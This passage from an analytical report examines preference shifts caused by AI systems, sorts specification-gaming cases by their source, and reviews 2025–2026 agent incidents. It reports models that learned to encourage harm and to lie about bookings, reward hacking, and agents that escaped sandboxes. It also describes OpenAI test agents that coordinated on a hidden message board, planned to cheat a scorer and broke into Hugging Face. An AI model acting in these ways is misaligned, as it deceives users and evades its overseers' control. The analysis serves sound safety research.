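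Initial reward also favours lock-in. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will work to keep him one. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because Bob will ask for the same thing each time.

ParetoUD requires that, under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, the agent's policy scores at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent must choose one that no other improves on under some preferences without doing worse under others. In the example of the three series, if showing nothing scores 0, the reality show fails because it scores −4 under the user's initial preferences. For both Bob and Derek, ParetoUD permits only inaction.

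Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies this objective because it leaves preferences unchanged, but preferences can drift while the agent does nothing. The objective also favors any policy that improves on inaction for some preferences without harming others.

ParetoUD also has a less obvious weakness. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An agent can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and manages two. ParetoUD recommends this because drinking more scores higher under each fixed set of preferences. But Charlie's own score falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries and still misses his target.

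These small examples prove that each objective can go wrong but don't show how often it would. Several of them also add up scores that a person gives at different times, which assumes that Bob's −100 before the change and his 100 after it are in the same units. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute this assumption.

### Evidence from simulations

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what a recommender showed them. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting people towards those tastes. The researchers scored each recommender by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they developed when shown random items. They also trained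 recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, expanded objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, expanded objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement but scored worst by the preferences users would have had without its influence. With the expanded objective, its engagement fell by about 30%, but it did far better on the other two measures. This improvement is partly because the training rewarded those measures directly. The researchers had also designed the environment so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement. The experiment therefore shows that a recommender can find and use such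 an opportunity, but not that the opportunity exists on real platforms.

A company cannot read its users' preferences directly and would have to estimate them with a model. When the researchers did this, the estimated total for the original long-term recommender was 8.91, while the true total was 6.33. The original recommender still ranked below the version with the expanded objective, so the estimates would have led to the right choice. However, they made the worse system look safer than it was.

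In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence among therapy users who rewarded such answers. It also learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed. In one test only 2% of therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them and behave well with everyone else. It recognised them from clues about their character in the background information it received about each user. Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

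The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

Most of this behavior exploits existing weaknesses, and the lie about the booking changes a belief rather than a preference. The case closest to preference change involved simulated users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that they would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic and that they tested no real users.

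### Evidence from real users

Recent experiments with people have measured changes that a rating at the end of a conversation would miss. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to versions of a language model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship, while others kept their distance. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The warm versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

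These results complicate the choice between initial, current and final preferences. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would overestimate how much users will enjoy the warm model a month later. A developer who relied on how much users wanted to continue would draw the opposite conclusion from the same month's data.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied AI that frequently affirms users' views. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When they could choose between styles of response, most preferred the affirming one because it made them feel understood rather than because its advice was better.

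Some apparent changes in preference may really be learning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one in the future, including those who had asked for a human. They may have come to want something different from emotional support, or they may have learned that an AI provides more of what they already wanted. The second explanation is plausible for such a short conversation, and it would mean that they corrected a belief about AI rather than changed their preferences.

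In a separate study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only if the conversations were personal. New information might explain this shift too, since people who discuss other topics learn less about how an AI handles personal ones. Researchers could test this by telling some participants in advance what such conversations are usually like and seeing whether the shift shrinks.

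A lasting change in users' behaviour can also come from a change in the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' reactions to the campaign and rearranged their feeds, and users stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. Someone who saw only the engagement might conclude that the campaign had changed what users wanted.

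Training on user ratings may reinforce influence that users would reject on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and identified those that might weaken a user's grasp of reality or reliance on their own judgement. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings suggest that the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated exists in practice, although they cannot show whether the conversations changed anyone's preferences.

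### Whose preferences should count

Philosophers worked on this problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of how much each values an outcome. For the three series, let w be the weight on the user's initial preferences and 1 − w the weight on the final ones. The documentary always scores 10, the thriller scores 16 − 8w and the reality show scores 18 − 22w. The documentary is best if w is above 3/4, the reality show is best if w is below 1/7, and the thriller is best if w is between those values.

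The average compromises between selves instead of favoring one, but someone has to set the weights. It also counts the preferences of a self that the agent created. A user might accept this for tastes that develop through ordinary experience but not for tastes that a recommender instilled to sell advertising, even though the numbers in the table would be the same.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), questions whether a person can fill in such a table. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what something is like when nothing else could, and also change what they care about. People therefore cannot know beforehand how much they will value the result. Paul suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover the new life and the preferences it would bring. An agent could use other parents' reports to estimate how people usually feel afterwards,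 but in Paul's view, someone who decided on such statistics alone would be setting aside their own point of view on a very personal choice. An agent that respects this would describe the choice, including that it may change the user, and leave the decision to them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. People hire a trainer partly to push them when they are tired, but few would accept a news feed that tried to convert them. The role provides the information that the mathematics lacked, much as custom fills in terms that a contract leaves out. The approach works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which may be both a trainer and a news source on the same day. Norms also change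 over time, and widely used AI systems may influence how.

Kanwal and Tran start from the claim that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern the influence. They describe preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. Their proposal is to pursue an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

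- the system should not create too much conflict between the layers;
- the person should endorse the course of events when looking back on it;
- the system should limit how far and how fast it shifts preferences;
- it should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate;
- when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. The second relies on the person's final preferences, so on its own it would allow anything the system could persuade the person to endorse. The third limits such persuasion, and the fourth forbids using lies to achieve it. Kanwal and Tran do not test the proposal, and they leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the limits.

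### Re-asking, expiry dates and limits on influence

The simplest remedy for preferences that change on their own is to ask again. An agent that orders coffee can ask every few months, and one that deletes files can ask just before deleting them. For preferences that people form when they see results, the agent can show an early result, such as a full shopping basket before payment. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would want to step in. In a user study, people rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. The researchers also identified a group of "hands-off" users who rarely intervened. These users are likely to discover an unwanted purchase only when it arrives, so they probably need the early result most.

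Asking a user to reconfirm an instruction can defeat its purpose if the user meant it to bind their future self. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells an assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. If the assistant asks whether she still wants the rule, she'll probably say no because she is hungry. It would be better to ask her, when she sets the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a day's delay, which would stop most impulsive orders and still let her change her mind.

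An instruction can also have an expiry date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a user stops wanting something. The chance that they have wanted it the whole time is 0.95³, or about 86%, after three months and 0.95¹², or about 54%, after a year. Asking the user each quarter whether to renew the instruction therefore catches many changes early, but it requires four questions a year.

If a user doesn't renew an instruction before it expires, whether it lapses or stays in force should depend on which mistake is easier to undo. An instruction to delete old files every week can safely lapse, because the user can delete them later, but an instruction never to delete tax records should stay in force until the user cancels it. Expiry dates don't prevent lock-in, since a person whose preferences the agent has shaped will willingly renew.

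Lock-in calls for limits on influence. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the preferences that a person is expected to have under the agent's policy with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between them at step t, the agent must satisfy two conditions:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is a total budget and δ is a limit for each step. Suppose an app raises a user's taste for short videos above the baseline by 0.02, then 0.05, then 0.09. The total of 0.16 is within a budget of 0.20, but 0.09 exceeds a per-step limit of 0.08.

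The second condition is meant to limit how quickly preferences shift. As written, it limits how far they are from the baseline at any time, so it allows a sudden jump of 0.08 in the first step. To limit the speed, it would have to bound the change in Δ between consecutive steps. The budget also counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a single shift of 0.05 that persists for ten steps uses 0.50, even if the agent does nothing more.

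Any such limit requires an estimate of what the person would have wanted without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. A platform could approximate it by giving a random group of users a plainer version of the agent, as Kirk and colleagues did with a comparison group that talked to the AI only once. This gives a group average, which can hide opposite shifts in different people.

Users can also limit the influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that a recommender affects their opinions and respond by consuming less of its content. It proves that this can prevent or restrict unwanted shifts in opinion while people still get some benefit from the platform. This only works if users notice the influence while they still object to it, which Bob could do before his first conspiracy video but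 not after he has become a believer.

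## Well-known specification-gaming cases sorted by source

Researchers who report specification gaming usually describe in detail what their agent did but say little about what they had expected. This makes the source test harder to apply to famous cases than to invented ones. The ten cases below are among the better documented. Five of them, from StarCraft, Pokémon, NetHack and a fusion reactor, come from Dharna and colleagues, who gathered many of their stories directly from the researchers involved.

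Adding a missing clause to the reward, such as "hitting the same target twice earns nothing", would have prevented almost every failure in the table, so the table lists omitted context as the source only where the designers already knew the missing fact and why it mattered. Confidence is high where a researcher's account or a later repair points clearly to one source, and low where two sources fit about equally well or nobody recorded what the designers believed.

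| Case | Stated objective | What the agent did | What the designers had believed | Most likely source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego block | Raise a point on the red block | Flipped the block over | A raised brick must be in the arm's grip | Belief about the agent, or a coding error | Low |
| Racing boat | Score points in CoastRunners | Circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets | The score would reflect finishing the race | Belief about the world | Medium |
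| Robot hand | Win human comparisons of video clips | Hovered between the camera and the object | Evaluators thought the hand had grasped the object | Belief about the agent | High |
| Walker | Probably distance travelled | Hooked its legs together and slid | No statement from the designer | Belief about the world | Low |
| StarCraft shields | Damage enemy units | Let shields recover, then attacked again | No clear statement | Belief about the agent | Low |
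| StarCraft handover | Win battles | Left the area so that the game's own AI took over | Rising rewards meant that the agents were learning to fight | Belief about the world | Low |
| Pokémon | See new screens | Stayed near moving flowers and water | New screens would come from exploring | Belief about the world | High |
| NetHack | Stand next to the Oracle | Hallucinated an Oracle | The task was a good test of playing NetHack | Belief about the world | Medium |
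| Fusion reactor | Keep the plasma stable | Used coils in a way that strained the machine | The physicists knew this was a bad idea | Omitted context | Medium |
| Text continuation | Earn low ratings, because a bug had reversed the reward | Wrote only sexually explicit text | The code still rewarded high ratings | Coding error | High |

### One symptom, different sources

In the boat, Pokémon and shield cases, the agent found a reward it could collect repeatedly and stayed to do so. The designers seem to have made different mistakes, though an observer could reasonably group all three cases together.

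CoastRunners gives players points for hitting targets along a race course, but not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

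The researchers discovered that the course lets a boat score more by circling than by finishing. This is true whoever steers, so their false belief was about the world. We could be more confident of this attribution if they had recorded what they knew about the targets. If they knew that targets reappear but expected the agent to race anyway, they were wrong about the agent. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere. This identifies the fact that mattered, but it is not a source test, because moving the targets changes the world and not the designers' beliefs.

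In the Pokémon case, the programmer Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game's world. His program kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent left the first room but then stayed in the starting town, where flowers, water and wandering characters kept producing new screens. Whidden may have overlooked these animations or misjudged how much they would alter a shrunken screen. Either way he was wrong about the game, because the screen would change like this for any player who stood there. He solved the problem by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new.

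The StarCraft researchers rewarded a team of agents for reducing enemy units' health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. The agents learned to spare Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover and attack again. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, describes the behaviour but not what the team had expected. Regenerating shields are a basic rule of the game, though, so the researchers probably knew about them when they included shields in the reward. If so, they failed to foresee how the agents would exploit the rule, which is a false belief about the agent.

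A fourth example fits none of the sources well. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the upper levels of the dungeon killing monsters, although the aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom. Researchers commonly train NetHack agents on the game's score, and may know that a high score is not the same as a win. Adding a reward for winning would not have helped, because the agents would almost never have earned it. When designers knowingly use a poor proxy because they have nothing better to train on, correcting their beliefs or completing their instructions may not prevent the failure.

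### Cases with several specifiers

A robot hand learned from people who compared pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand positioned itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

This repair comes close to a real source test because it corrected what the evaluators believed about the hand without changing the task or the training method. That belief was about the agent, since it would have been true if the hand had really held the object.

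The researchers presumably also made a mistake, in thinking that people could judge a grasp from one camera view. That mistake is about the world, because it concerns human eyesight and the camera. If they had known that one view wasn't enough, they could have added the lines from the start. The two mistakes together caused the failure, and the table lists the evaluators' mistake because the repair is direct evidence of it.

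In the fusion reactor case, the objective left out something that part of the team knew. Machine learning researchers working with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to keep plasma stable using a reactor's magnetic coils. The controller used some coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said in an interview that a human engineer would have known not to do this. The physicists asked the researchers never to use the strategy again, and the researchers retrained the controller without those coils.

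The team as a whole had the missing knowledge, so omitted context is the natural label. But the people who wrote the reward may never have heard of the danger, in which case the source for them would be a false belief about the world. Riedmiller also recalls that the physicists were very surprised the strategy worked at all. A false belief that these coils could not stabilise the plasma would explain why they saw no reason to forbid them. But they do not appear to have considered the question beforehand, so a plain omission seems more likely.

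### Bugs in simulators and graders

A bug usually leads to a specification failure only if the designer is wrong both about whether the bug exists or matters and about whether the agent will find it. This makes it hard to say whether the designer's false belief is about the world or the agent.

In the game NetHack, the Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach the Oracle, which they thought would be a good test of learning to play the game. The agent achieved a 40% success rate, higher than any earlier agent's, without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. When one of them happened to look like the Oracle, the grading program recorded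 a success.

Whoever wrote the grading program seems to have believed that an Oracle on the screen is always the real one, which is false no matter who plays. But earlier agents had not exploited the mistake, so someone who knew about it could still have thought that no agent would. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found it because their method explores more effectively.

The rule that a correction should be as small as possible helps here. Telling the authors that an agent will eat a mould in order to see a false Oracle also tells them that a false Oracle counts as a success. The second fact alone would have let them fix the grader, so the smaller correction is about the world. A general warning that agents find bugs would be about the agent, but they would not know from it what to fix. This fits the rule that a bug unknown to the designer counts as a false belief about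 the world.

Applying this rule requires knowing whether the designer knew about the bug, and the other two cases provide little evidence about that. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the walker's slide to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, but this is their reading, not the designer's. In the StarCraft handover, agents learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won battles for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team saw rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. This belief explains why nobody noticed the problem sooner, but it cannot explain why the objective was wrong, because the team formed it after training had started. The classification depends on whether the team knew that the game would take back control at the boundary, which Foerster does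 not say.

The distinction is even harder to draw when the grader is a trained model. Samvelyan's team built Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts to make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier scored each response. The search produced text so unusual that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the system filled its archive with prompts that did not elicit unsafe responses.

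The team's belief that the classifier could recognise unsafe responses may have been true of ordinary text. A weaker search might have produced only ordinary text, which suggests a false belief about the agent. But the classifier would misjudge the same strange text whoever wrote it, which suggests a false belief about the world. Telling the team either fact might have prevented the failure, and neither correction is clearly smaller, so this case belongs in both categories.

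### Cases with disputed causes

The flipped Lego block is probably the most famous case in the table and one of the hardest to classify. Krakovna and colleagues blame a reward that described the intended outcome too loosely. But in the original report, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues say the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

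The team may have chosen that point deliberately. If so, they were wrong about the agent, since they knew that turning a brick over puts its bottom on top but didn't foresee that the arm would do it. Or they may have meant to use a different point and made a coding error.

Popov and colleagues explain why they trusted height as a sign of grasping. They write that a brick at least 3 cm above the table "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This is unusually good evidence of their reasoning because they wrote it to explain a design, not to excuse a failure. However, the passage describes the reward they finally used, and they may have reasoned differently about the version that the arm exploited.

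They also mention an arm that would not stack the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the final design, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 and stacking it earns 1. If the earlier version had similar values, an arm that held on to the brick was probably missing out on reward, which would be a failure to learn rather than a specification failure.

Some cases have several causes, each of which may have been enough to produce the failure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes models that used paid labellers' choices to learn to summarise text. The models trained on the most labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

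Labellers preferred the copies to summaries written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. The paper offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. This would be omitted context. The second is that the labellers may have relied on copying as a quick check and paid less attention to the qualities the researchers cared about. If the researchers had trusted them to judge those qualities, this would be a false belief about the world. Careful labellers with the same instructions might still have rewarded accurate copies, and hurried labellers might have ignored better instructions, so preventing the copying may have required both better instructions and more careful labelling.

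A failure can have one cause but several possible repairs, which are easy to mistake for several causes. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post, argues that the reward and the training environment were both at fault when hiders in a game of hide-and-seek used a physics glitch to push a ramp out of the play area. But a designer who did not know about the glitch had only one false belief. Had they known about it, they could have fixed the physics or penalised the loss of the ramp.

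### Coding errors as a fifth source

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also describes a plain coding error. In this part of the work, the researchers trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone. The reward r came from human ratings, and a penalty kept the model close to natural language. If ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives a continuation y of a text x the probability

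π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model stayed fluent. In effect, the exponent became −r/β. Suppose that β = 1 and that two continuations, equally likely under the original model, have rewards of 2 and −2. The intended policy would choose the first e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the second, and the flipped signs would invert that ratio.

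"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce text that people would rate poorly. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

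Here, the team chose the right objective, but a sign error in the code changed it before it reached the agent. Knowing more about language models or labellers would not have changed the reward they meant to write. In the boat case, by contrast, the researchers chose the score because they thought it reflected finishing the race. One could still say the team had a false belief about the world, because anyone who learned about the sign error would have corrected it, but that belief did not affect which objective they chose.

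The error did not come from omitted context either, because the instructions covered explicit text and the code reversed their effect. The case also falls outside the definition of misspecification in *Expectation Alignment*, because nobody on the team would have expected rewarding low ratings to produce good results.

A fifth source, transcription error, is therefore worth adding. We can identify one by stating in plain words the objective the agent received and asking whether the specifier would recognise it as the one they meant to give. OpenAI's researchers would have recognised "score as many points as possible", and the fusion team would have recognised "keep the plasma stable", even though both objectives left something out. The team behind the language model would have immediately rejected "write what people rate lowest". A user who types the wrong folder name also makes a transcription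 error.

The new category does not settle every case. The Lego block remains uncertain because "the wrong reference point" could describe a bad choice or a slip, and only the team could say which point they meant to use. The category of transcription errors should also stay narrow. If it covered every reward program that behaves unexpectedly, it would include the NetHack grader, whose developers may have written exactly the check they intended.

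### Selection, hindsight and the missing preference changes

These cases are a poor guide to how common each source is. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI had "acted in a way that surprised its creators", and supplied an example to show how surprising a story should be. People are surprised when something contradicts what they expected, so such a request favours failures caused by designers' false beliefs over those in which an agent ignores a requirement its designers knew they had left out.

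Coding errors are probably underrepresented too. The 2019 paper calls its bug remarkable because the output was fluent but as bad as possible. Most sign errors produce gibberish, and researchers fix them without reporting them.

A result can also surprise researchers without being a failure. Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, and thought it could not travel without its feet touching the ground. When they removed the rule that ended a run if the body dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and propelled itself on its hips. The physicist Mario Krenn believed the equipment he gave a search program could produce a quantum state with at most nine dimensions of entanglement. The program found one with ten, which led to a new technique and a published paper. Both beliefs were at least as definite as any in the table, but the researchers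 welcomed the results, so neither belief caused a failure.

Hindsight weakens the evidence about the cases that did fail. The StarCraft researchers published their work in 2019 and described its failures for a collection that appeared in 2026. By then they knew what the agents had exploited. People who write "we assumed" after a failure may have firmly believed the assumption or never thought about it. The boat's designers also used the word "assumed" after the failure, though much sooner.

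Retelling a case can also change its apparent source. OpenAI describes the boat's reward as the game's ordinary score, while Krakovna and colleagues call it a shaping reward, which guides an agent towards a goal. A designer who adds a shaping reward has presumably thought about how the points will affect behaviour, but one who adopts a game's existing score may not have.

None of the ten cases involves a designer who later wanted something else. This is partly because the experiments had clear goals, such as winning a battle or stacking a brick, and researchers had little reason to change them during training.

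The way people gather cases also makes changes of mind less likely to be included. People asked for examples of surprising AI behaviour are unlikely to report a change of mind, because it is something the researcher does. It also leaves few traces, because the researcher can rewrite the reward and start another run.

The copied summaries come closest to an exception. The researchers had wanted models that did more than copy, but then found that copying kept the summaries truthful, which the paper counts as an advantage. In a sample of 30 for each type of text, 26 summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers may have come to value accuracy more after seeing the results, or they may have wanted both qualities all along. Published papers rarely record such a shift, so the lack of examples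 is weak evidence of how often people change their minds when an agent works for them for months.

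## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 sorted by source

Most of the agents in the older cases had only a reward to follow. An agent built on a language model has two stated objectives: the instruction that a user or evaluator gives the finished model, and the reward its developer used to train it. A failure can originate at the instruction level, the training level or both. These agents also write out much of their reasoning, so investigators can sometimes see whether an agent understood what people wanted.

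### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

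The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Many agents had an impossible task, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Some of them looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and, while doing so, found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared software service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

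OpenAI wanted an accurate measure of what its models could do. Under the instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI thought the agents could not reach the open internet or each other, and it had not meant to give them impossible tasks. The agents did not know how the scorer worked.

Correcting the mistake about the tasks would probably have prevented most of the trouble. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets are impossible, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks it used have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Choosing the tasks is part of stating the objective, and an evaluator who knew which tasks were impossible could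 have left them out. If the staff who launched the test did not know that some tasks were impossible, the source is a false belief about the world. If they knew and expected the agents to give up, the source is a false belief about the agent, since OpenAI's models rarely gave up on any task.

The mistake about isolation explains how the agents could do so much damage, but it is unlikely to be the source. If OpenAI had known how the agents would get out, it would have closed the gap and still asked them to do the same thing. Closing the gap is equivalent to locking the folder in the disk case. Some of OpenAI's staff also had a warning on 27 June, when they traced unusual network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service as a message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired and replaced the service,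 then restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

Telling the agents how the scorer worked would probably have prevented the attack too, because they could have cheated without it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they thought the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check, so the flags would have earned full marks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer they imagined.

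OpenAI's failure to tell its agents that they could cheat unobserved was not the source. Telling them would have removed the symptom, but OpenAI would still not have got an honest measurement. The source test has to be whether a correction would have brought about the intended outcome.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, as a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more convincing, because many of the agents were already sure their task had no solution. But the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

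On either account, the agents never satisfied the stated objective, so their behaviour, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, was not a specification failure at the instruction level. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. The false belief about the tasks put them under pressure to cheat, but it cannot explain why they gave in.

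The message board also makes it harder to determine what the agents had been told. Once an agent joined, other agents sent it requests and assignments, which it may have treated as instructions. This would not be surprising, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Any agent that did so was taking some of its instructions from specifiers that OpenAI did not know existed.

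### Smaller incidents with clearer sources

OpenAI found three incidents in its training runs while looking for the origins of the break-in, and these are easier to classify. The fourth case below comes from a Reddit post collected by Mittal and colleagues.

| Case | What the agent had been told | What the specifier apparently believed | What went unsaid | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
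| Spreadsheet | Complete a spreadsheet using linked files | The agent could open the files | What to do if it could not | Belief about the world |
| Dated post | Make a post on a test website show a given update time | The website let users set the time | To use only the website's own controls | Belief about the world |
| Hidden library | Rebuild a program by comparing outputs with a hidden copy | The copy was out of reach | Little, since the task was to work without the copy | Belief about the world |
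| Support tickets | Resolve customers' tickets quickly | A ticket marked resolved meant a solved problem | That customers had to confirm the fix | Omitted context |

In the spreadsheet case, the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. It tried to break through to the internet, failed, and happened to leave a file on the shared software service. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database it could not reach, and left a note on the same service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and these became the first message board. If OpenAI had known the files were out of reach, it would presumably have supplied them or dropped the task. If someone had meant to supply the files but a configuration mistake withheld them, the failure would instead be a transcription error.

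The agent in the dated-post case did exactly what it was told. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there. The designers might have prevented this by learning that the website lacked a time setting, or by telling the agent to use only the website. They probably left out that instruction because they thought the website could do the job, so their false belief counts as the source.

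The agent with the hidden library found a weakness in the setup, read the program it was supposed to rebuild and copied it. The grader rewarded this because it checked only the result. The designers had misjudged their own setup, and this would have been a mistake whichever agent they trained.

I put less weight on the ticket case because it rests on one user's short account. The agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Whoever chose speed as the measure surely knew that customers should be satisfied, which suggests omitted context. But they may have expected the agent to close tickets only when the work was done, which would be a specific false belief about the agent.

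Some incidents leave plenty of evidence of symptoms but little evidence of their source. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that the agents used the wiki to cheat during tests. An outsider can reconstruct such posts from a wiki's edit history, but the history cannot show what OpenAI had asked the agents to do or what it thought they could reach, so it does not rule out any of the sources.

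### What users complain about

Incidents that make the news are a skewed sample. MANDATE, the taxonomy of complaints about AI agents, is based on Reddit posts that cover more ordinary failures. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 reports of failure in 4,367 posts. Agents that stopped too early, ran on too long or wasted resources account for 29.0% of the reports, and failures to follow instructions or plans account for 26.8%. The rest involve misrepresentation (17.3%), overstepping or misjudging the agent's authority (15.7%), social failings such as flattery (6.8%), exposure of information (2.5%) and passing a check while missing its point (1.9%).

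The table lists the more relevant categories. The last column is a judgement based on the category definitions, and individual reports will differ.

| What the agent did | Reports | Share | Could omitted context explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% | Rarely |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% | No |
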